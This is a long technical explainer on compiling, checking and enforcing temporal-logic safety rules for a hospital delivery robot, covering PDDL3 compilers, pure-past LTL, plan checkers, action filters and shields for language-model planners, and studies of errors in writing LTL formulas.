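In the version of the hospital where disinfection wears off after an hour, we assume the robot has a single tray, so it never holds waste and medicine together. The rule needs one new fluent, `contaminated`, which is true if the robot has handled waste and has not been disinfected since. The robot starts the day clean with an empty tray, so the fluent starts false.

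| Action | Precondition | Effects | Added by the compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up waste | tray empty | `waste` true, `disinfected` false | effect: `contaminated` true |
| drop waste | `waste` | `waste` false | nothing |
| disinfect | none | `disinfected` true | effect: `contaminated` false |
| stand idle for an hour | none | `disinfected` false | effect: if `waste`, then `contaminated` true |
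| pick up medicine | tray empty | `medicine` true | precondition: `¬contaminated` |

The new fluent tracks the same condition as the monitor's `contaminated` state, so a robot that has only stood idle may still pick up medicine. The goal stays the same because the rule uses weak until, which lets the robot finish its shift dirty. If the engineer had used until instead, the goal would also need `¬contaminated`.

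The entry for standing idle is a *conditional effect*, which happens only if its condition holds when the robot takes the action. This effect is easy to forget, but without it a robot could disinfect itself while still carrying a waste bag, wait an hour, drop the bag and pick up medicine, a sequence the formula forbids.

### The constraints in PDDL3

PDDL3 offers five constraints on the trace that don't involve time limits:

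| Constraint | Meaning | LTLf formula |
|---|---|---|
| `always p` | p holds in every state | `G p` |
| `sometime p` | p holds in at least one state | `F p` |
| `at-most-once p` | p holds during at most one unbroken stretch | `G (p → (p W G ¬p))` |
| `sometime-before p q` | if p holds in a state, q held in an earlier one | `¬p W (q ∧ ¬p)` |
| `sometime-after p q` | if p holds in a state, q holds then or later | `G (p → F q)` |

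Here p and q may not contain temporal operators, so PDDL3 covers only a few fixed shapes of LTLf formula, not arbitrary nesting. The isolation rule and "enter the operating wing at most once" both fit these shapes. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on planning under temporal constraints, uses the same five shapes.

The disinfection rule does not match any of them. `sometime-before medicine disinfected` is too weak because a robot that starts the day clean satisfies it at once and may then carry waste and medicine in any order. `sometime-after waste disinfected` requires the robot to be disinfected eventually, which the staff never asked for. The engineer can add the fluent `contaminated` and write `always ¬(contaminated ∧ medicine)`, but then has to keep the fluent up to date by hand. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini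 and Scala, 2022) puts constraints on actions instead of states, which suits rules about acts such as picking up waste.

PDDL3 also has timed constraints: `within`, `always-within`, `hold-during` and `hold-after`. The delivery rule becomes `always-within 10 request delivered`. These constraints are easy to mistranslate. In 2022, De Giacomo and colleagues published a formula for `hold-after n p` that no plan of more than n+1 actions can satisfy. Their 2023 table marks the operator as corrected and gives a new formula, which accepts a plan if p holds at some instant after n, or in the last state if the plan ends by then. The new formula doesn't require p to keep holding, although an engineer might expect that from the name.

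### Compiling PDDL3 without automata

A compiler for all of LTLf has to deal with nested formulas, and the usual way is to build an automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, avoid automata by handling only the five constraints. Their compiler, TCORE, makes these changes:

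| Constraint | New fluent | Change to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| `always p` | none | block any action that would make p false |
| `at-most-once p` | p has held | block any action that would make p true again after it stopped |
| `sometime-before p q` | q has held | block any action that would make p true if q has never held |
| `sometime p` | constraint met | record when p holds, and add the fluent to the goal |
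| `sometime-after p q` | constraint met | set it to false when p holds without q and to true when q holds, and add it to the goal |

The compiler enforces the rules in the first three rows through preconditions because no later action can repair a violation. A later action can still repair a violated `sometime-after`, so the compiler checks that rule only at the end of the plan.

TCORE uses *regression* to compute what must be true before an action for a formula to be true afterwards. A fluent is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action doesn't make it false. The compiler replaces each fluent in the formula with that condition. For `¬(contaminated ∧ medicine)` and the action "pick up medicine", `medicine` becomes "true" and `contaminated` stays as it is, which leaves `¬contaminated`, the precondition in the hand-made table. If regression leaves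 a formula unchanged, as it would for driving down a corridor, the compiler adds nothing to that action.

Bonassi and colleagues show that the compiled problem has a solution exactly when the original does. This result covers only the translation, so if the domain description wrongly leaves the robot disinfected after it picks up waste, the compiled problem contains the same mistake.

They compared six systems on 416 problems from five domains, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The three compilers passed their output to LAMA, a planner built on Fast Downward.

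| System | How it handles the constraints | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| TCORE | compilation by regression | 311 |
| LTL-E | compilation through automata, possibly exponential in size | 235 |
| OPTIC | inside the planner's own search | 228 |
| MIPS-XXL | inside the planner's own search | 143 |
| SGPLAN | inside the planner's own search | 50 |
| LTL-P | compilation of polynomial size, with extra actions | 19 |

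TCORE's lead was largest in the Rover domain, where it solved 92 of 94 problems and LTL-E came second with 35. OPTIC was often faster on the problems it could solve, because it has no compilation step.

The way the researchers built the problems limits what the totals show. They took planning problems with *preferences*, which a plan may break for a penalty, and ran several planners on them, including LAMA with Percassi and Gerevini's compiler from *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*. They then turned the preferences that a found plan satisfied into hard constraints, so every problem has at least one solution. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how quickly a planner can report that rules contradict each other, which a hospital with contradictory rules would want it to do.

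### When there are many objects

TCORE did badly in one domain, TPP, where it solved 22 of 98 problems and LTL-E solved 58. TCORE has to *ground* the problem first, which means writing out each action once for every combination of objects it could apply to. An action that moves one of 200 boxes between any two of 50 rooms has 200 × 50 × 49 = 490,000 ground versions. TCORE did not finish this step for several TPP problems.

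*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers that avoid grounding. LiftedTCORE applies regression to the general form of an action, such as "move box b from room x to room y". The Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC) doesn't use regression and adds the same checks to every action. Because those checks test the current state, LCC detects a violation one step late. If the robot enters the isolation room, it can take no further actions, including `fin`, the action that must end every plan.

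Problems compiled by TCORE averaged about 21,000 actions, while those compiled by LiftedTCORE averaged 7 and those compiled by LCC averaged 8. LCC took 0.003 seconds to compile a problem and TCORE took about 5. But LAMA solved nearly as many problems with TCORE as with the compilers that produced fewer actions. Of 280 problems based on the latest International Planning Competition, it solved 246 with LCC, 245 with TCORE and 238 with LiftedTCORE. It solved 158 with LTL-C, an older automaton-based compiler, but LTL-C could not process two of the seven domains. The gap was much narrower on the 200 problems LTL-C could process, where LAMA solved 173 with LCC, 173 with TCORE and 165 with LiftedTCORE.

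LAMA itself grounds the problem, so the saving is only temporary. The lifted compilers should help more with planners that never ground, but Mantenoglou and colleagues note that those planners have limited support for the complicated preconditions and conditional effects that compilation creates. TCORE did best in their tests on problems with hundreds of constraints. A lifted compiler has to put a check for room 12 into the general "move" action, whereas TCORE changes only the ground actions that could affect room 12. Grounding might therefore work better for a hospital with a separate rule for every room and compartment.

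Robots that handle objects often plan with *streams*, procedures that generate possible grasps, positions and paths while the planner is running. *When Automata Meet Streams* (August 2026) explains why earlier compilations don't fit this setting and develops one for stream-based planning. Many earlier compilations need a complete list of objects in advance, which can't include grasps that haven't been generated yet. Compilers such as LCC add bookkeeping actions, which interfere with the cycle of planning, sampling and refining. LiftedTCORE avoids both problems, but it compares action parameters with named objects, which conflicts with the way streams work.

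### Rules that look back: pure-past LTL

TCORE is fast partly because it accepts so few kinds of formula. *Pure-past LTL* (PPLTL) has the same expressive power as LTLf, but its operators refer only to the present and the past:

| Operator | Written | True at instant i exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| yesterday | `Y p` | i is not the first instant, and p held at i−1 |
| once | `O p` | p held at some instant from 0 to i |
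| historically | `H p` | p held at every instant from 0 to i |
| since | `p S q` | q held at some instant k, no later than i, and p held at every instant after k up to and including i |

A trace satisfies a PPLTL formula if the formula is true at the *last* instant, so the isolation rule is written `H ¬isolation`. Without the `H`, a robot could spend all day in the isolation room as long as it left before the end.

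The disinfection rule becomes

`H ¬(medicine ∧ (¬disinfected S (waste ∧ ¬disinfected)))`.

The "since" part is true exactly when the robot has handled waste and has not been disinfected since, so it means the same as the fluent `contaminated` in the hand-made compilation. The whole formula means that the robot has never handled medicine while contaminated.

A planner can keep this formula's truth value up to date without storing the trace. `p S q` is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and `p S q` was true one instant ago. "Historically" works in a similar way, since a rule has always held if it holds now and had always held before. The disinfection formula needs two stored values, one for contamination and one for whether the robot has ever broken the rule. Here they are for the unsafe order of actions:

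| Instant | Action just taken | Contaminated | Rule broken so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | no | no |
| 1 | pick up waste | yes | no |
| 2 | drop waste | yes | no |
| 3 | pick up medicine | yes | yes |
| 4 | disinfect | no | yes |

With a forward formula, the solver has to track what the rest of the trace must still satisfy, which can take far more states. For example, the auditor's rule from an earlier section says that the robot must have tested its brakes exactly k steps before the end. For k = 20, the forward formula leads to a deterministic automaton with 2,097,152 states. Written backwards, the rule is `brake` with 20 "yesterday" operators in front of it, which takes 20 stored values. Those values can form about a million combinations, but the planner only has to deal with the ones it reaches.

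De Giacomo and colleagues turn this idea into a compiler called Plan4Past. It adds one fluent for each "yesterday" or "since" in the formula, treating the other operators as abbreviations of these. Every action gets the same extra effects, which store the current values for use at the next instant. The goal requires the whole formula to be true. The compiled problem is polynomial in the size of the original, has no extra actions and has exactly the same plans. The same compilation works when actions have uncertain outcomes. Planning is then EXPTIME-complete in the size of the formula, compared with 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf.

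Plan4Past does not change the actions' preconditions, so the planner can keep extending the plan after the robot picks up medicine at instant 3, even though the goal can no longer be reached. TCORE would have blocked that action.

### How fast Plan4Past is

In 2022, De Giacomo and colleagues first measured the overhead of compilation. They took ordinary competition problems, rewrote each goal as "the goal has held once" and solved both versions. Over 102 problems about stacking blocks and 150 about lifts, Fast Downward took about as long on the compiled version as on the original. They found the same on two domains with uncertain outcomes. This goal is about the simplest a temporal formula can be, so the test shows that compilation adds little running time for simple rules but doesn't show how much it adds for hard ones.

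They also compared Plan4Past with two compilers that build the automaton explicitly. The rivals generally ran out of time earlier as the goals grew. But the tools that had set the standard for goals with certain outcomes were not available, so the team could not include them until a second study, published in 2023. There, De Giacomo and colleagues tested Plan4Past against two LTLf compilers on 152 problems, again with LAMA as the planner:

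| Source of the goals | Problems | Plan4Past | Exponential compiler | Polynomial compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier LTLf research | 32 | 32 | 20 | 32 |
| written for this study | 120 | 90 | 60 | 16 |
| total | 152 | 122 | 80 | 48 |

Most of Plan4Past's lead comes from PPLTL goals that its own developers wrote to strain all three compilers. On the goals from earlier research, it solved as many problems as the polynomial compiler but was roughly ten times faster. Those 32 problems leave out one family of LTLf goals, with several nested "until" operators, because the researchers found no easy way to write them in backward form. The results are good evidence for rules that have a short backward form, but they provide little evidence about other rules.

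Later papers extend the work to uncertain outcomes. *FOND Planning for Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic Goals* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues) presents an encoding that adds only a few fluents, for strategies that must always succeed and for those that may retry. A 2025 journal article covers both kinds of planning and reports that Plan4Past performs better overall than approaches based on LTLf.

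### When compilation makes plans longer

The polynomial compiler solved few of the harder problems because it adds *synchronisation actions*, which update the automaton between one real action and the next. In one set of block-stacking problems, the average plan had about 8 real actions and 125 synchronisation actions. The final step deletes them from the plan before the robot carries it out, but the planner still has to search for them. The exponential compiler needs no such actions, but the compiled problem can become enormous. It compiled only 7 of the 21 harder block-stacking problems.

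Nebel (2000), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, gives a general way to think about this choice. He considers one planning language at least as expressive as another if it can state the same domains and plans about as concisely. A translation between them may take any amount of computing time, but its output must be of polynomial size. Nebel then classifies translations by how much they lengthen plans. A translation preserves plan length exactly if it adds at most a fixed number of actions, as LCC does with its single `fin` action. Other translations preserve plan length only linearly or polynomially.

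The way the translation changes the actions also can't depend on the initial state or the goal. Otherwise the translation could solve the problem and output a trivial one with the same answer, and all planning languages would count as equally expressive.

TCORE, LCC and Plan4Past all produce conditional effects, which some planners don't support. A translation of polynomial size can remove conditional effects if plans may grow polynomially, but Nebel proves that none can if plans may grow only linearly.

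Suppose the robot has twenty compartments. Standing idle for an hour then has twenty conditional effects, one for each compartment that might hold waste. An engineer whose planner lacks conditional effects could replace the action with a separate version for every combination of full and empty compartments, which makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 versions. The engineer could instead use a single "stand idle" action followed by twenty small actions that check one compartment each. This keeps the domain small, but every idle hour takes 21 steps in the plan. Nebel's theorem rules out a general method that avoids both problems, though shortcuts may still be possible in a particular hospital, for instance if the robot only ever carries waste in one compartment.

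### Rules that are hard to write backwards

PPLTL and LTLf can state the same rules, but a short formula in one may have no short counterpart in the other. Rules with "never", "before" or "since" tend to read well backwards. Consider instead

`(locked U unloaded) U nurse`,

which means that a nurse must arrive, and that at every instant before she does, the tray must stay locked from then until the robot is unloaded. The unloading may happen after she arrives. Looking back from the end of the trace, the engineer has to state three things: a nurse has arrived, every obligation from before her arrival has since been met, and the tray was never unlocked while an obligation was outstanding. Each further "until" makes the backward version harder to write and to check.

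Automatic translation is possible but can be extremely slow. The best algorithms that De Giacomo and colleagues knew of in 2022 take triply exponential time in the worst case. A triply exponential function such as 2^(2^(2^n)) equals 65,536 for n = 2 and a number with 78 digits for n = 3. Nobody had proved that translation has to be this slow, so a faster algorithm may exist.

For common rules, an engineer can avoid translation by using a ready-made backward formula. De Giacomo and colleagues list these formulas for PDDL3's constraints and for the standard patterns of Declare, the business-process language. In the 2023 study, they checked each pair of formulas by turning both into automata and testing whether the automata were the same. A hospital could run the same check on its own short formulas. For more complicated rules, the researchers recommend PPLTL only if the rule can be stated concisely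 in it from the start.

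## What changes when plans are checked instead of computed?

The planners described so far use the safety rules while they search. Another option is to have a separate system, often a language model, propose the plan, and to use the rules only to accept or reject it. A rule that is hard to plan with can be easy to check, because a planner has to find a compliant trace among an enormous number, while a checker only has to read one.

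### Why checking one plan is cheap

The checker runs the plan through the domain description to get its trace. A plan with 200 actions passes through 201 states, even if the domain has more than a billion. The checker then works backward from the last instant, filling in a table with a row for each instant and a column for each subformula. Each entry depends only on smaller subformulas at the same instant and on the row for the next instant, following the same rules for `G` and `W` that produced the disinfection monitor. The last instant has no next row, so there `G f` holds if f holds, and `p W q` holds if p or q holds.

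Here is the table for a robot that picks up medicine before it disinfects. V is short for `¬medicine W disinfected`, and the rows run backwards because the checker fills them in that order:

| Instant | Action just taken | waste | medicine | disinfected | V | waste → V | G (waste → V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | disinfect | no | yes | yes | true | true | true |
| 3 | pick up medicine | no | yes | no | false | true | true |
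| 2 | drop waste | no | no | no | false | true | true |
| 1 | pick up waste | yes | no | no | false | false | false |
| 0 | (start) | no | no | yes | true | true | false |

The whole formula is false at instant 0, so the checker rejects the plan.

Checking a plan this way takes time proportional to the length of the plan multiplied by the size of the formula. The auditor's rule from an earlier section, that the robot must have tested its brakes exactly 20 steps before the end, has 26 subformulas. For a plan with 200 actions, and so 201 states, a computer fills in 201 × 26 = 5,226 entries almost instantly. A planner that has to allow for jammed doors may need a deterministic automaton with 2,097,152 states for the same rule.

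Checking helps less with some rules and plans. The shortest plan for a problem can be exponentially long, and then even reading it takes too long. A single trace can't settle the return rule, which concerns what the robot could have done, or the privacy rule, which compares routes for different drugs. If a plan passes through 20 doors that may each jam, it can have more than a million traces, and the checker has to cover them all.

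A checker also doesn't produce plans. If a language model proposes a compliant plan one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, the hospital will need ten attempts on average. If no compliant plan exists, the model can keep proposing noncompliant ones indefinitely, whereas a solver might prove that none exists.

### How often do language models propose dangerous plans?

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* measures this with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks. Its safety specifications are deliberately simple. Each one counts the dangers a plan triggers and requires the count to be zero at the end. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife. Placing it on the table adds to the count if a child is nearby, but placing it in a closed drawer does not.

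The benchmark shows the language model that a child is near the table but hides the danger conditions, so the model has to infer the risk. A validator then simulates the plan and reads the danger count. Many earlier benchmarks instead used a language model as the judge, which can give different verdicts on the same plan.

The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4 per cent of them, but about 28 per cent of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the safest, but nearly one in five of its working plans still triggered a danger, as did more than half of Claude-Sonnet-4.5's. These rates would probably be lower across the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose the harder tasks based on where a panel of seven models failed. They ran the tests in November 2025, and newer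 models may do better.

A model that plans badly can look unsafe just because few of its plans work. The validator can therefore make each action's preconditions true before simulating it, so that it can count the dangers even in a broken plan. The 18 open-source models, which had 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, found working plans for 0.4 to 99.3 per cent of tasks, but all avoided danger in 38 to 57 per cent. The share of tasks a model completed safely was close to the product of these two rates. Larger open-source models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

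When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, the average safety rate of seven models fell by 18.6 percentage points. A real hospital robot has many actions that don't matter for a given delivery, so the results without the added actions may be optimistic.

A checker given the danger conditions would catch all of these plans, but somebody has to write the conditions. The benchmark's developers used a language model to write them and automatically checked that a planner could find both a safe and an unsafe plan and that the danger made sense. Human reviewers still rejected 32.6 per cent of the tasks that passed these checks. Some of the rejected tasks had settings that were implausible for a robot, so the figure doesn't measure how often the danger conditions were wrong.

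Checking only the counter's final total can also miss problems that are fixed before the plan ends. The formalism allows actions that reduce the count, such as cleaning up a spill, so a robot could spill water in a corridor, clean it up an hour later and finish with a count of zero, even if a patient slipped in the meantime. A temporal formula such as `G ¬spill` would reject that plan.

### When a language model writes the checker's input

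Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested whether a language model could prepare everything a checker needs. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 planning problems and proposed plans in English, taken from a benchmark called PlanBench. The model translated each plan into a transition system, with a variable for each fact and a `stage` variable that keeps the actions in order. It also wrote the goal as an LTL formula of the form `F goal`. An established model checker, NuSMV, then tested the system against the formula. The researchers compared this with simply asking the model whether the plan was valid:

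| Model | Method | Correct verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | translate, then check | 52.06% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o | judge directly | 80.37% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | translate, then check | 95.89% | 6.87% |
| GPT-5 | judge directly | 99.59% | 0% |

Both models did worse with the checker than without it. The accuracy figures understate the gap because they exclude cases where NuSMV could not use the translation and so gave no verdict. If those cases counted as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with the checker would be about 89 per cent.

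Ramani and colleagues still prefer formal verification, because a language model's own judgement comes with no guarantee. But NuSMV's guarantee covers only the translation, and in some cases GPT-5's translation passed without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. The experiment also provides little evidence about safety rules, since the formulas only require the plan to reach its goal. A hospital that already has a domain description in PDDL can avoid most of the problem by running the plan through that description, so that the language model has to translate only the rule.

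### Plans that are programs

Some language models write plans as programs with branches and loops, so one plan can produce many different traces. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) turns such a program into an automaton and uses a model checker to test it against every possible sequence of sensor readings. Twenty true-or-false sensors allow 1,048,576 combinations of readings at each step.

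To avoid checking long programs, the researchers state a theorem that safe programs stay safe when the robot runs them one after another, as long as the step from one program to the next does not itself complete a violation. The disinfection rule shows that this condition is too weak. Suppose one program picks up waste and drops it, and another picks up medicine. Each complies with the rule on its own, and nothing forbidden happens at the handover, when the tray is empty. But when the robot runs the second after the first, it picks up medicine while contaminated. The proof covers the traces before and after the handover separately, so it misses a violation that spans both. An engineer can fix this by starting the second program's monitor in the state where the first one's monitor stopped.

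Checkers can also help train planners. *SLoSa* (2026) trains small language models with a reward that distinguishes unreadable plans, failed preconditions, safety violations, missed goals and successful plans. This training makes compliant plans more likely but doesn't guarantee that any particular plan complies, so the robot still needs a checker during operation.

### Filtering each action

If a plan breaks a rule at its second action, the effort spent generating the rest is wasted. A filter avoids this by checking each action as the language model proposes it. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman et al., 2023) describes an early version. A person writes safety rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert verifies the formulas. The system then combines the formulas into one automaton, which works like the monitors in earlier sections. For each proposed action,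 the filter works out which state the automaton would reach and rejects the action if no path leads from there to an accepting state. It then adds an explanation of the violation to the prompt, because without one the model tends to propose something similar.

The filter also controls whether the robot may stop. In one example, a robot put a book on a shelf and tried to stop. The rules required the robot, after shelving the book, to visit the television and put some mail on the office table, so the filter made it continue.

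The researchers tested this "safety chip" with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, with up to five rules per task. In one set of tests, the rules concerned only the order in which the robot visits rooms, and in the other they also covered objects. Here are the shares of runs in which the robot completed its task and in which it broke no rule:

| System | Rooms: completed | Rooms: safe | Objects: completed | Objects: safe |
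|---|---|---|---|---|
| language model without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| language model with the rules in its prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| safety chip with verified formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

They also tried the chip on a four-legged Spot robot, with two tasks and up to ten rules each. The chip again prevented every violation, and the robot completed 98 per cent of its tasks. With the rules only in the prompt, the robot completed just as many tasks but was safe in only 34 per cent of runs, and in none when there were more than five rules. The test was small, with two runs per task, but it suggests that language models follow rules less reliably as the list grows, while the chip does not become less reliable.

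*SELP*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, uses *constrained decoding*, which applies the formula to the language model's probabilities. The model writes a plan piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. In the paper's example, a drone may not visit landmark A before landmark B, but the model gives A a probability of 0.75 and B only 0.19. Once the model has chosen A and the automaton shows that this breaks the rule, the program sets A's probability to zero and rescales the rest. This raises B's probability to 0.76 and prevents the model from choosing A again at this step.

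The SELP experiments covered drone navigation and moving objects around a table. The rules were fairly complicated, with automata averaging about 350 states. SELP improved the safety rate, the share of tasks finished in line with the command, by 20.4 per cent for the table tasks. For the drones, the improvement over the best earlier planner was 10.8 per cent according to the abstract and 11.63 per cent according to the introduction. The drone plans were also about 20 per cent more efficient.

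Part of the efficiency gain comes from additional training. Wu and colleagues produced the training plans through a brute-force search of the automata, choosing the plan that ran fastest in simulation. SELP therefore still relies on computed plans, although the search happens before anyone gives the robot a command. A language model also produces the formulas, and a vote selects one of its translations, so the filter guarantees compliance only with the selected formula.

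A filter that approves one action at a time can let the robot reach a state from which it can no longer achieve its goal. Xu, Liu and Kong (2026) make this criticism of the safety chip in *SafePilot*. Their system checks a whole plan and, if the plan fails, prompts the language model for an entirely new one. This avoids committing the robot to a bad beginning, but it also discards good beginnings, and the system stops after a fixed number of attempts.

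*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, keeps the filter but covers more than the safety formula. It guarantees that a language model's plan satisfies its preconditions, ordering rules and goal, as long as someone has encoded them. It treats each complete action as a single unit and enforces the spelling of actions separately from their meaning, which cuts the memory required from over 107 terabytes to under 2 gigabytes.

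### A move that a filter allows and a shield blocks

The automaton in a filter like SELP's represents the formula and contains no map of the hospital. It can show that a rule is still satisfiable in principle, but not that the robot has a way to satisfy it from where it is. Suppose the only rule is `G ¬isolation`, and the hospital has five locations:

| Location | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| dock | go to the corridor |
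| corridor | go to the dock, go to the ward, or enter the airlock |
| ward | take the hall door to the corridor, or take a ramp that leads to the corridor but sometimes drops the robot in the airlock |
| airlock | none of its own, because a conveyor carries the robot into the isolation room |
| isolation room | forbidden |

If the language model proposes entering the airlock, the filter allows it because the airlock isn't the isolation room and the formula's automaton still has a path to an accepting state. Once the robot is inside, the filter detects that the next move breaks the rule, but the conveyor moves anyway. If the language model is still writing the plan and the robot hasn't moved, the only result is a failed plan. But if the robot carries out each action as soon as the filter approves it, the robot ends up in the isolation room.

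A *shield* works out in advance from which states the robot can stay safe whatever happens. The computation starts with every state that doesn't violate the rule. It then removes each state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes:

1. The initial set contains the dock, corridor, ward and airlock.
2. The airlock goes, because the conveyor always leads to the isolation room.
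3. The dock, corridor and ward stay, because each has at least one action that is certain to keep the robot inside the set.

The shield then blocks every action that might leave the set. In the corridor, it blocks entering the airlock. In the ward, it blocks the ramp, even though the ramp usually works. A checker for finished plans would reject a plan that goes through the airlock, but it would accept one that uses the ramp if its domain description listed only the ramp's usual outcome.

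For a rule about history, such as the disinfection rule, the shield works with pairs of a planning state and a monitor state. The computation for each pair is simple, but there may be hundreds of millions of pairs. Computing a shield is a synthesis problem, with the worst-case complexity described in an earlier section. The hospital only has to solve it once for each building and set of rules, and the shield can then protect the robot whatever plan it is following.

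A shield can also enforce the return rule without a substitute such as the battery rule. The engineer uses the marking algorithm from an earlier section to find every state with no route to the dock, and adds those states to the forbidden ones. The shield then keeps the robot out of the storeroom that has the self-locking door.

### A shielded robot that takes orders in English

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a language model. The model translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that specify the robot's gait, speed and posture. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, the slope and the battery level. The 37 bits allow about 137 billion combinations at each step, so the researchers wrote numeric rules, such as a maximum speed of 3 on slippery ground, instead of listing the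 combinations. At each step, the shield either passes the model's action to the robot or replaces it with one that complies with the rules.

The walking robot uses a language model and a shield instead of a fully synthesised controller. Full synthesis would need a formal model of real terrain, which would be intractably large if detailed and could make the robot too cautious if simplified. The shield needs formulas only for the safety rules, and these are usually shorter than a full description of good walking. The language model handles everything else.

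The researchers simulated four kinds of robot in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario:

| Source of the commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| human operator | 495 | 0 |
| language model | 560 | 0 |
| language model that receives explanations of the corrections | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, a robot with a human operator broke a rule about once per scenario, or once every 20 seconds of simulated time. The shield took about a tenth of a millisecond per step. Explaining the corrections to the language model reduced its repeated unsafe proposals by about 59 per cent, but some remained, so explanations can't replace the shield.

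The researchers also tested odd commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are". In these tests, the shield reduced violations from 123 to none, but average speed also fell from 10.95 to 7.08. The shield changed only about 7 per cent of the actions. If the speeds use the controller's scale from 0 to 15, those changes alone could lower the average by only about one point, so most of the slowdown must come from something else, such as later commands continuing from a slower pace.

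The zeros show that the software does what the theory predicts, but not that the theory fits a real building or hillside. One of Rodríguez and Sánchez's example assumptions is that the slope changes by at most two units per step, and their simulator generates slopes with exactly that limit. A real robot stepping off a kerb could break this assumption, and the shield's guarantee would then no longer apply. The researchers describe the simulation as a first step and are working on tests with a physical robot.

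### What happens if the formula is wrong

Each of the three designs offers a different guarantee, and each depends on more than the formula:

| Design | Guarantee | What else must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| checking a finished plan | this plan complies | the domain description, including the outcome of every action |
| filtering each action | no approved action makes the formula impossible to satisfy | the fluents' values at each step, and the map must still offer a compliant way to continue |
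| shield | the robot can always continue without a violation | the model of everything the environment might do |

All three enforce a wrong formula as strictly as a right one. Yang and colleagues tested the safety chip both with formulas that an expert had verified and with formulas that no expert had verified. Without verification, the share of completed tasks in the tests with rooms fell from 98 to 76 per cent, which they attribute to mistranslated rules, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 84 per cent. In the tests with objects, completed tasks fell to 88 per cent and safe runs to 94 per cent. The filter worked the same way in both conditions, so the difference comes from the formulas. Even with unverified formulas, the chip was much safer than putting the rules in the prompt, although it completed fewer tasks.

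A mistake in the domain description has the same result. In the example from the first section, the description omits an effect of picking up waste, so a filter or a shield will allow each action of the unsafe plan, just as a checker will accept the whole plan.

A shield can make a badly chosen substitute look especially convincing. If the engineer builds a shield from the battery rule, it guarantees that the charge never falls to 30 per cent, but the robot can still trap itself in the storeroom.

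## How often do people and language models write the wrong formula?

Planners, filters and shields enforce a formula even when it is wrong, so the safety of the hospital's robot depends on how often engineers, and the language models that translate for them, write the wrong formula. Researchers have measured error rates for both, and the rates are high even for rules one sentence long.

### Reading and writing LTL

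*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports four rounds of questions, run over two years to find out how common mistakes in LTL are. Two of the researchers had earlier attended a talk about LTL in robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's brief introduction to the logic.

The first round, with 90 students, was mainly for finding good questions. Students wrote questions for one another, and a program chose which to show, favouring those that had already caused disagreement. The most revealing questions then went to 57 other students, then to 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and finally to 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. All the students had taken classes on LTL, and most of the researchers worked in formal methods. The formulas were short and described either a toy locomotive or a panel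 with three coloured lights.

| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

People made mistakes about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. Some formulas counted as wrong were correct under another reasonable reading of the question. For example, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must first be off. The 57 students gave 18 such answers, and excluding them would lower the students' error rate from 47 to about 41 per cent. The team clarified some questions before testing the researchers, so clearer wording may explain part of the researchers' lead. Nobody was supposed to use a solver to test a formula's meaning, although an engineer at work would probably have one.

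### The missing "always"

The commonest mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". Greenman and colleagues recorded 64 cases of a missing or, more rarely, superfluous "always" among roughly 176 wrong formulas. In the disinfection rule, the mistake would look like this:

`waste → (¬medicine W disinfected)`

Without `G` in front, the formula applies only at instant 0. The robot starts its shift with an empty tray, so `waste` is false at that instant and every trace complies, including one in which the robot picks up medicine right after dropping waste. A writer can also leave out an "always" further inside a formula. For example, `G (waste → ¬medicine)` only forbids the robot to handle both at once. If the robot has a single tray, it can't do that anyway, so this version adds no restriction either.

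English probably encourages the mistake. "After handling waste, handle no medicine until disinfected" contains no word for "always", because people assume that a rule applies all day. Readers make the same assumption about formulas. One question showed a formula without "always", which meant that if the red light is on now, it will be on three states later. Four researchers and four of the eleven students in the last round read it as a rule about every moment. A colleague reviewing the engineer's formula may therefore assume the "always" and not notice that it is missing.

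### Until, read in the wrong way

When reading formulas, people had the most trouble with "until". Many thought that `p U q` allows q never to happen, as weak until does. About half of the 57 students made this mistake when translating formulas into English, as did most of the 11 students in the last round and two of the researchers. The mistake appeared in only two of the formulas that people wrote, but so many answers misused "until" in other ways that Greenman and colleagues had little confidence that people could use it correctly.

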